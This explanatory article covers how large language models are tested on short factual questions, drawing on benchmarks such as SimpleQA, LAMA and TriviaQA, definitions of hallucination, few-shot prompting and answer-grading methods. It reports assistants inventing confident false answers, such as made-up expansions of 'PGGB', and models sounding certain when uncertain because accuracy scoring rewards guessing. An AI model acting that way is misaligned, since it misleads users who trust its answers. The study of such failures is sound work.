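# Testing large language models on factual questions, and the problem of fabricated answers

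## What does a test of factual questions measure?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them who won a prize, when a law took effect or what an acronym stands for. The replies are often right, but when a model lacks a fact, it often gives a specific, confident and false answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. Researchers therefore test models on benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with known answers, and publish the share that each model gets right. The meaning of that share depends on how the researchers choose the questions, what help they allow the model, and how they count the replies that are not right.

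### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these: p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the text people wrote as probable as possible. The model learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them by hand. For example, "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in many documents, so a model that predicts those documents well must give "Paris" a high probability there. The model answers a question by continuing a text in which someone has just asked it.

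Nothing in this procedure signals that a fact is missing. The training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that must continue the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date is the natural continuation, so the system may well supply one even if his birthday never appeared in its training text.

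The later stages of training, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions, answers in a conversational tone and sometimes declines to answer. These stages reduce fabrication but do not eliminate it, partly because of how most tests award points.

### What counts as a factual question

A factual question used for testing is short and has one checkable answer that does not change over time. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 such questions. Its question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right; they had to ask which city or which company. They also had to name a season if they asked who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*. Each writer had to link to a web page that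 supported the answer, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. The benchmark includes questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on what day a Carrie Underwood album went gold.

Other tests add further conditions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) allows only one fact per question and rules out yes/no questions, which a model can guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is meant to test knowledge of a subject rather than of a particular page, so it excluded a question about the date when the documentation for the programming language Python was last modified.

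The builders also choose hard questions. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. A model that scores 40% on such a set therefore does not necessarily get 60% of everyday questions wrong. Short questions are also only a small part of what people ask for, and Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on them also writes long answers accurately.

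What a test measures also depends on whether the model has outside help. In closed-book testing, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents and no search. In open-book testing, it may search, or it receives documents before it answers. Cheng and colleagues run both kinds. In their closed-book test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus only 30.6%. In their search test, Claude scored higher, with 73.2% to Gemini's 63.9%. The two tests use different questions, so these figures don't measure the benefit of search, but the reversal is good evidence that recalling facts and finding them are separate abilities. The two are still related. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge of a field to search it well, since it must, for example, make sense of an acronym before it can look for the right thing.

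### Four outcomes and one number

Jackson and colleagues sort replies into four groups and illustrate all four with a single question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer, the one the test builders consider correct, is 24.8.

| Outcome | Reply to the coal coke question |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | 25 |
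| Wrong | 28.0 |
| Abstained | Not certain of the exact value without checking a source |

Not every test has all four classes. SimpleQA has no class for partly correct replies, and under its written definitions a reply that gives only part of the answer and contradicts none of it is classed with the abstentions.

The headline figure on most benchmarks is accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, including those the model declined to answer. A wrong answer such as "28.0" therefore scores zero, the same as "not certain". The difference matters to the person who asked, who would know to look elsewhere after reading "not certain" but has no reason to after reading "28.0".

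Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much this can hide. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for both, and Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own set-up.

| Model and source of the figures | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, Kalai and colleagues | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, Kalai and colleagues | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

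The percentages differ between the two runs, but the pattern is the same. o4-mini is the better model on accuracy alone. But by OpenAI's figures, it would give two more right answers and forty-nine more false ones than the other model on a hundred of these questions.

The FACTS closed-book test contains a milder case. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-5 on accuracy, 57.0% to 55.7%, but it declined to answer only 1.9% of questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. So o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per hundred questions, and GPT-5 about 31. Counting only errors would be no better than counting only correct answers, because a model that declined every question would make no errors and be useless. How many points each outcome should earn is a separate dispute.

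### Fabricated answers and other errors

On 11 November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" All three made up an answer. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, began by noting that the letters could mean different things in different contexts, but then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that this was a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would also have been a good answer.

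Asking three assistants one question can show what a fabricated answer looks like, but not how often models produce them. A fabricated answer is a specific false answer that a model states as fact without having the correct information. Most of the literature calls this a hallucination.

The last part of that definition causes trouble, because a tester sees the reply and not what the model had to go on. Wrong replies have other origins:

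- A slip of reasoning. One FACTS question asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years, and a model that had all three could still add them up wrongly.
- An outdated fact, which was true when the developers collected the training text.
- A popular myth, which the training text repeats so often that the model has learned it well.
- A misreading of a text that the user supplied.

In a closed-book test, the model has no supplied text to misread. Questions with stable answers rule out most errors from outdated facts, and questions about a single fact leave little room for reasoning errors. Myths are also an unlikely source of error when the questions are about obscure award winners. It is therefore reasonable to treat most wrong answers on a benchmark like SimpleQA as fabricated, although this is an inference about the model and not something the test measures.

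*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality more formally, according to what the reply should agree with. Factuality is correctness against an outside authority, while hallucination is inconsistency with material that the model had access to. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the user's input. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

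Most of the examples Bang and colleagues give concern the Olympics. In one, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo. That has been false since the Paris Games of 2024, but it agrees with the training text, so they count it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. If the model had named Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer would be an extrinsic hallucination, as would a description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. To illustrate intrinsic hallucination, they give the model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and ask where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is still a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Popular myths, like outdated facts, count as failures of factuality, since the model has reproduced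 what it learned.

This scheme is useful in practice because the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain when it is uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas giving it documents to consult adds knowledge. A developer who lumps the two problems together may apply the wrong remedy. The scheme is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. As a sensible proxy, Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and ask about things that do not exist. Jackson and colleagues instead judge replies against authoritative sources, whatever the training data contained, so they count an outdated answer as wrong. Two studies may therefore count different replies as hallucinations, even if they calculate the rate with the same formula.

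### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defends the borrowing because hallucinated text, like a psychological hallucination, seems real at first glance. Its definition, which became the standard one, is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That made sense for the tasks researchers then had in mind. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. Unlike a translation task, a closed-book question provides no source to compare the answer with.

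Even when there is a source to check the output against, classifications of hallucination disagree. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) compares three of them on a toy task in which a program must describe a cheap Italian restaurant. The first puts "a veggie restaurant", which the input does not support, in the same class as "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which the input contradicts. The second separates those two but puts "a veggie restaurant" in the same class as "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although only the shorter description leaves out the cuisine and the price. The third sorts errors by whether a number, a name or some other word is wrong. Van Deemter proposes asking whether the output follows logically from the input, and whether the input follows from the output.

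Comparing the output with the input works for restaurant descriptions but not for open question answering, where it is hard to say what the input is. If all the training text counts as input, the input contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The remaining option is to ask whether the output is true, but van Deemter thinks people can't always settle that objectively, especially for something like a political essay. This is a strong objection to hallucination rates for free-form text, but a much weaker one for short factual questions, whose writers have taken great care to ensure that each has one checkable answer.

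Liu and colleagues try to keep the term "hallucination" useful by asking researchers to specify, for each test, what counts as true, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Without such a specification, researchers may disagree about the same reply. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may call this a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering may not. Under the proposal, a reply counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by the test's stated standard. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases in which a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident, which they regard as a fault of incentives. Their formal test is based only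 on the claims in the reply, however, so it cannot identify this kind of guessing, which Kalai and colleagues consider the central problem.

Surveys of the field have found no agreement on the term "hallucination". Narayanan Venkit (2024) examined 103 publications and questioned 171 practitioners, and Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), some critics object to the metaphor, arguing that the model does not misperceive anything because it is indifferent to truth. Researchers also disagree about what to call it instead. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) cites a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication", while others favour "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive. The same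 paper gives "confabulation" a new technical meaning, errors that persist when the tester rewords the prompt.

Agreeing on a term would still not account for how serious an error is. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, imagines a system that summarises a medical consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably matters little. Accuracy on a set of factual questions counts all errors equally, so a false expansion of PGGB lowers a model's score as much as a false load limit for a lift.

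## What did few-shot prompting show, and how did it shape later tests?

The practice of having models answer short questions from memory and publishing one accuracy figure took shape between 2019 and 2020. The best-known example is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (another word for weights). The researchers placed a few dozen solved questions before each new one and left the model unchanged. The questions and the rule that a model gets no credit for answering "I don't know" both came from earlier work.

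### Filling in a blank

Before GPT-3, language models were poor at answering questions directly. Its predecessor, GPT-2, correctly answered about 4% of one set of Google queries. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models on sentences with a missing word, a form closer to what models see in training. Their test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), starts from a fact such as Dante's birth in Florence. A hand-written template turns the fact into "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks about 21,000 words by how well each fits the gap. The main score is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right word first.

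BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters that was trained to fill in hidden words, did best. On about 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, but a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation (the same city for every birthplace, say) would have scored 22.0%. BERT scored 74.5% on relations where each item has a single partner, such as countries and capitals, and 24.3% on those where both sides can have several. On a separate set of birth dates, it scored 1.4%.

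Petroni and colleagues noticed that even when BERT guessed wrong, its answer was usually of the right type, such as a company or a city. It named IBM as the developer of the JDK, a software kit that belongs to Oracle, and gave Rome as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. LAMA had no way to record that a model didn't know an answer, because it counted the top-ranked word as the model's guess, and some word always ranks first. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", BERT's first choice was "Hess", with a probability of about one in a thousand. For the city where the composer Adolphe Adam died, it gave Paris a probability of about 60%. The score didn't take this difference into account, although the same experiments found that BERT was right more often when its first choice had a high probability.

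For some relations, rewording the template also changed the same model's results, so Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports this, describing experiments in which a more varied set of prompts significantly raised BERT's LAMA scores. The original test required every answer to be a single token, which ruled out most full names. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts* (2024) points out that fill-in-the-blank tests can underestimate models that learn by predicting the next word. Newer tests of such models mostly use questions.

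### The closed-book exam

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) moved to real questions. They used Google's T5, which is pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text and can therefore write answers of any length. They fine-tuned it on thousands of question-answer pairs to produce the literal text of the answer when given only the question. Most systems of the time searched Wikipedia first, which T5 could not do. Roberts and colleagues compared answering with a search to an open-book exam and answering without one to a closed-book exam, and these names remained in use.

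On a set of trivia questions, T5's accuracy rose with model size, from 29.1% for the version with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the one with 11 billion. Further training with salient-span masking, which hides names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and trains the model to restore them, raised the largest version's accuracy to 60.5%. Hiding random stretches of the same sentences brought no significant gain, so the improvement came from practice on names and dates, not simply from more Wikipedia text.

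A system that searches can usually show what it read, but Roberts and colleagues wrote that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". They did not count how often this happened, and their scoring did not require it.

### Three sets of questions

GPT-3 was later tested on the same three datasets that Roberts and colleagues had used. All three were originally designed to test systems that could consult a document or a database.

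For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 question-answer pairs written by quiz enthusiasts from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question is which 20th-century artist painted "Nude Descending a Staircase" (Marcel Duchamp). Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) observe in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* that people who write such questions already know the answer and tend to pack in clues.

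Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built Natural Questions from queries that people typed into Google, such as "what does the zip in zip code stand for" (Zone Improvement Plan). They kept queries of eight words or more and had annotators look for the answer on a Wikipedia page.

*Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) introduced WebQuestions, which takes its questions from Google's search suggestions and its answers from Freebase, a database of facts. A typical item asks which airport is closer to downtown Houston (William P. Hobby Airport). The questions are in lower case and some have typing errors, according to *Information Extraction over Structured Data* (2014), which quotes "what is the name of justin bieber brother". Some answers are also odd. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the answer to what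 Isaac Newton is famous for is "Physicist". The answer to who won the state of Texas in 2008 is "Esperanza Andrade", although John McCain carried the state in that year's presidential election.

Natural Questions originally allowed systems to abstain. Its annotators found no suitable answer on the page for 51% of the queries, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept those queries because they considered deciding whether to answer "a core part" of the task. Researchers dropped this part when they adapted the dataset for systems that aren't given a page. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with a short answer, of at most five tokens. Roberts and colleagues left out the "unanswerable" label, arguing that a model could hardly predict it without seeing the page. This was reasonable, because the label meant only that one Wikipedia page lacked the answer, not that a model would. TriviaQA had never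 tested abstention. Joshi and colleagues mention in a footnote that their data would allow it, but leave it to future work. By 2020, every question in the standard closed-book sets came with an answer, and a model could never gain by declining to give one.

### What a few-shot prompt contains

Fine-tuning requires a new set of examples, often thousands, for every task. Brown and colleagues wanted a model that could pick up a task from its prompt, as a person can from an instruction or a couple of demonstrations. They tested GPT-3, without changing its weights, on prompts with no solved examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot), and as many as would usefully fit (few-shot).

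For the three question sets, few-shot meant 64 examples. The same format with only two, using questions from WebQuestions, looks like this:

| Line | Text given to the model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q: What school did Burne Hogarth establish? | Question of the first example |
| 2 | A: School of Visual Arts | Its answer |
| 3 | Q: What is Isaac Newton famous for? | Question of the second example |
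| 4 | A: Physicist | Its answer |
| 5 | Q: What airport is closer to downtown Houston? | The question under test |
| 6 | A: | Left open for the model to continue |

After two short answers, the most likely continuation is another short answer. The examples supply the format (a phrase, no explanation, then stop) and some of the dataset's conventions, such as giving an occupation as a reason for fame. They contain nothing about Houston, so "William P. Hobby Airport" has to come from the model's weights. If it isn't there, the model is still more likely to name another airport than to say it doesn't know, because every answer in the prompt so far has been definite.

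Another test in the same paper, LAMBADA, shows how much the format alone can matter. The model has to give the last word of a passage, but a prompt without examples doesn't show that exactly one word should follow, so the model may continue the sentence in some other sensible way. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples. With several examples in a fill-in-the-blank layout it scored 86.4%, but with only one it scored 72.5%, perhaps because one example was too few to make the pattern clear. The smallest model in the series fell from 42.7% without examples to 22.0% with them.

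For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew new examples at random from the dataset's training questions, which reduces the effect of any one selection on the overall score. Where a dataset had separate development questions, they tried several numbers of examples on those and used the number that scored best. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its examples or only recognises a kind of text from its pretraining data.

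### GPT-3's scores

Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with two kinds of fine-tuned system, closed-book (T5) and open-book (RAG). RAG searches 21 million 100-word passages of Wikipedia before it writes an answer (*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, 2020). All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| System | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
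|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 64.3 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 68.0 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 71.2 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 50.1 | 34.5 | 37.4 |
| T5-11B with salient-span masking, fine-tuned | 60.5 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with search | 68.0 | 44.5 | 45.5 |

GPT-3's surprising result was on TriviaQA. With one example and no documents, it matched a system that had been fine-tuned on the task and could search Wikipedia, and with 64 examples it was 3.2 points ahead. On WebQuestions it came close to the better T5 model, but on Natural Questions it trailed every fine-tuned system in the table.

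Small gaps in the TriviaQA column deserve some caution because the scores come from different parts of the dataset. GPT-3's zero-shot and one-shot scores are for the public development questions, while its few-shot score is for the official test. Scores on the two parts can differ greatly. The better T5 model scored 60.5% on the official test but 51.0% on the development questions that Roberts and colleagues used. GPT-3's few-shot lead over T5 is a safer comparison because both scores come from the official test.

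Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 6.9 points on TriviaQA, 15.3 on Natural Questions and 27.1 on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data, and that the examples let it adapt. They suspect something similar for Natural Questions, and add that its questions tend to concern fine details from Wikipedia, which the model may not have absorbed.

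The first part of this explanation is convincing. GPT-3 had the same weights with and without examples, and 64 random question-answer pairs will rarely contain the answer to the next question. Most of the 27-point gain on WebQuestions must therefore have come from questions for which GPT-3 already had useful information but, without examples, did not give it in a form that counted as correct.

T5's results point the same way. After fine-tuning, even the smallest version, with 220 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 27.0% on Natural Questions, nearly twice GPT-3's zero-shot score and only three points below its few-shot score. On TriviaQA, the same small T5 scored 29.1%, less than half of GPT-3's zero-shot score. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of questions from the same source had probably taught it which answers the dataset accepts and, where training and test questions overlap,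 some of the answers themselves. It is unlikely that the small model contained more knowledge than GPT-3 about the things people ask Google. A zero-shot score on an unfamiliar dataset therefore partly measures how well the model predicts which answers the dataset accepts.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models in the same series. Few-shot accuracy rose with size on all three datasets, as this selection of four shows:

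| Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 9.7 | 19.6 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 21.0 | 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 29.9 | 41.5 |

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" interprets the smooth growth in accuracy with model size as a possible sign that larger models absorb more knowledge. The larger models did not train on more text, since every model in the series trained on 300 billion tokens. But larger models also make better use of examples in the prompt. On WebQuestions, examples added under 4 points for the smallest model and about 25 for the one with 13 billion parameters, so part of the growth in few-shot accuracy comes from a better ability to follow a pattern. Zero-shot accuracy also grew a little less smoothly, slipping slightly between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters on both Natural Questions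 and WebQuestions. TriviaQA best supports the idea that size brings knowledge, because accuracy there rose from 4.2% for the smallest model to 64.3% for the largest without any examples.

### The missing column

Even at its best, GPT-3 missed 28.8% of the TriviaQA questions, 58.5% of WebQuestions and 70.1% of Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues did not report what it wrote in those cases. Some misses were probably correct answers worded differently from the reference answers, since exact match accepts only the strings on a list. For the question of who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, one target answer they print is "Delloreese Patricia Early", followed by her dates of birth and death and her stage name, Della Reese. The other misses could have been false names and dates, or replies that gave no answer.

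GPT-3's misses were probably false names and dates rather than refusals to answer, because it had no post-training that might have taught it to decline, and its prompt contained 64 questions with 64 definite answers. But the published scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals, and the proportions can vary enormously between models with similar accuracy, as they did for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA five years later. GPT-3 failed to answer 70.1% of Natural Questions correctly, so that figure is an upper limit on how often it invented an answer there. The paper gives no lower limit.

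Brown and colleagues don't deserve much of the blame for this. They were testing whether a model could do without fine-tuning across more than two dozen datasets, and one standard score per dataset was enough for that. The problem arose when others kept using the same score to measure how far people could rely on a model's answers.

### How the format spread

Other developers adopted both the questions and the method. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 152 tasks, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Google's 2022 report on PaLM and Meta's 2023 report on the first Llama models also gave few-shot scores on both datasets. The datasets also stayed in use for open-book systems, their original purpose. For example, *REAR* (2024) trains a search-assisted system on Natural Questions and tests it on all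 three.

Shared software made the practice routine. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a free program that runs the same tests on any model. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, fixed the number of examples for each of its tests, such as 25 for one set of school science questions. Without such rules, rankings can mislead. Codesota's *Natural Questions* leaderboard lists LLaMA-65B at 39.9%, ten points above GPT-3's best, although LLaMA-65B has little more than a third as many parameters. The Llama 2 entry below it is labelled "5-shot", but the LLaMA-65B entry does not give the number of examples. Changing that number alone had doubled GPT-3's score on the same dataset.

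Even with the number of examples fixed, a tester has other choices to make. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using several prompts. Without examples, the model scored 25.3% with their standard prompt, 27.3% with a prompt from earlier work, and 29.5% when the prompt listed the answer options. Adding ten examples to the prompt with listed options raised the score to 43.7%. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored between 20.4% and 22.5% in every setup, so the choice of prompt also changed how far ahead Gopher appeared to be. On a reading test for school pupils, listing the options raised Gopher's score but lowered the scores of smaller models in the same family. The order of the examples can matter just as much. On some classification tasks, the same few examples can give results near the best on record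 in one order and near chance in another.

A pattern in the prompt can also make a model give a wrong answer when it has very likely learned the right one. In one TruthfulQA question, the model is told that people speak French in France, English in England and Welsh in Wales, and is then asked what they speak in Austria. Gopher, given ten examples in its prompt, chose "Austrian". Rae and colleagues think it may have done so because "Austrian" fits the question's pattern better than "German" does.

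### From examples to plain questions

Users of GPT-3 soon noticed that it would answer nonsense questions as if they were serious, and some tried to fix this with few-shot prompts. A sample prompt that OpenAI offered its customers mixed ordinary questions with absurd ones, such as how many squigs are in a bonk, and answered the absurd ones with "Unknown". These examples make "Unknown" a plausible continuation when a new question is absurd. But nonsense is easier for a model to detect than a gap in what it has learned, such as a particular person's birthday, and examples of nonsense do little to teach it to detect such gaps.

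In a related experiment, Rae and colleagues asked Gopher to check claims from memory. The prompt gave five examples of claims that Wikipedia supports, five of claims that it refutes and five of claims on which it has too little information. Using the probabilities that Gopher assigned to the labels, they could tell supported claims from refuted ones 78% of the time. Telling refuted claims from those without enough information was harder, and increasing the model's size beyond about a billion parameters did not help. The examples gave Gopher a way to express ignorance, but it could not use it reliably.

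Post-training changed factual testing more than any prompt did. An assistant trained to follow instructions can answer a question without 64 examples in the prompt, so newer tests such as SimpleQA leave them out. This is closer to how people use assistants, and it removes the long run of definite answers that had pushed GPT-3 towards giving another one. The result now also depends on how readily the developer has trained the assistant to decline. Few-shot prompts remain useful for models that have had only pretraining, which still need a pattern to continue.

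Many other methods from 2020 were still in use in 2026. Testers asked short questions with one reference answer, used closed-book tests to find out what a model had learned, and tended to report accuracy as the main score, which gives no credit for "I don't know". But SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience also record abstentions separately, restoring a distinction that Natural Questions originally made but that had been dropped by the time GPT-3 was tested on it.

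## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

The accuracy figures for GPT-3, T5 and Gopher all came from a simple program that compares two strings of text. Such a program is fast and always gives the same result, but it can't tell a false answer from a correct one that is worded unexpectedly. Most newer tests use a second language model as the grader. It recognises paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes, some of which affect the count of fabricated answers.

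### Exact match

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on its first Llama models, describes the usual procedure, called exact match. The program cuts the reply at the first line break, comma or final full stop. It then converts the text to lower case and removes articles, punctuation and repeated spaces. The reply counts as correct if the result matches any of the dataset's accepted answers.

The table shows how these steps apply to two replies. The first is made up for illustration, and the second comes from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023).

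| Step | A right answer that passes | A right answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the zip in zip code stand for? | What was the city of Beijing previously known as? |
| Reply | The Zone Improvement Plan. | Jicheng |
| After the cut | The Zone Improvement Plan | Jicheng |
| In lower case | the zone improvement plan | jicheng |
| Without articles and punctuation | zone improvement plan | jicheng |
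| Accepted answer, cleaned the same way | zone improvement plan | peking |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

Jicheng is an old name for Beijing, but it isn't on the list of accepted answers, and tidying the text doesn't make "jicheng" match "peking". A longer list would help here, but lists can also let incomplete replies through. Roberts and colleagues point out that the standard rules for Natural Questions count "Ringo Starr" as a correct answer to "Who are the members of the Beatles?", because a reply only has to match one of the four names.

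Trimming a reply before comparing it with the accepted answers can make a correct reply count as wrong. Rae and colleagues, who trimmed Gopher's replies in much the same way, print its answer to a question about how long the Earth's axis takes to complete one slow wobble. Gopher wrote "25,700 years", and the list of accepted answers had "26,000 years" and "approximately 26,000 years". Applied literally, the rule of cutting a reply at the first comma would reduce even "26,000 years" to "26".

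### Credit for shared words

*SQuAD* (2016), a test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, used exact match and token F1, a score that gives partial credit. If the reply has r words, the reference answer has g words and they share s words, then F1 = 2s / (r + g), which ranges from 0 to 1. The scoring program ignores articles and punctuation, takes each reply's best score against the accepted answers, and averages these scores over the questions.

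Human answers need this leniency too. In SQuAD, one person's answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when compared with other people's. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Ignoring "the", these answers have two and four words and share two, so their F1 is (2 × 2)/(2 + 4), or 0.67.

On factual questions, however, F1 can give a false answer the same score as a correct one. SimpleQA's reference answer to the question about the Carrie Underwood album is "October 23, 2018". If a model wrote "October 24, 2018", two of the three words in each answer would match, so the wrong date would score 0.67, the same as the correct reply.

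### Multiple choice

A tester can avoid comparing strings by offering a fixed set of options. If the model's probabilities are available, it doesn't need to write anything. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the letter to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on TruthfulQA this way. In the other, the tester attaches each option to the question on its own and calculates the probability the model gives that text.

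The second method has a bias towards short options, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Here is an invented case:

| Option | Tokens | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole option | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

Option A wins on the raw score, although the model gave every word of option B a higher probability. The usual correction divides the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which gives the averages in the last column and makes B win. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists two alternatives. One divides the logarithm by the option's length in bytes, so that models that split words differently can be compared. The other divides the option's probability after the question by its probability without the question,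 which stops a stock phrase from winning just because it is common. According to *OLMES* (2024), the GPT-3 researchers usually corrected for the number of tokens but used the last method for a few datasets where it worked much better.

Even after correction, multiple choice, like LAMA, cannot record that a model doesn't know the answer unless "I don't know" is among the options. The options can also help a model find the right answer without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each, where guessing gives 10%. Models that do see the question may not use these shortcuts. But on a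 set of hard maths problems, a model's multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with the marks for answers it wrote without seeing the options. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was marked right on multiple choice but wrong on its written answer.

### How many right answers does string matching miss?

Rae and colleagues remarked that Gopher tended to add extra information and so gave "many correct answers that are not scored as such", but they did not count them. Kamalloo and colleagues counted such answers among 1,490 different answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, collected from twelve systems, including InstructGPT, a post-trained successor to GPT-3. Two of the researchers judged every answer, using a search engine and without knowing which system had produced it. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person settled those.

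The table shows four of the twelve systems. The last column gives each system's accuracy when the researchers used InstructGPT as the grader. All figures are percentages.

| System | Exact match | People | InstructGPT as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 | 67.8 |
| DPR, with search | 45.9 | 58.8 | 55.1 |
| EMDR², with search | 53.2 | 73.1 | 68.4 |

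Under exact match, InstructGPT scored far below the search systems, but human judges ranked its few-shot version first. Its lead was about eight questions, too few to settle which system was best, but exact match clearly undercounted InstructGPT's correct answers. About two thirds of the zero-shot answers it marked wrong were right, so treating them all as fabricated would have overstated the problem about threefold.

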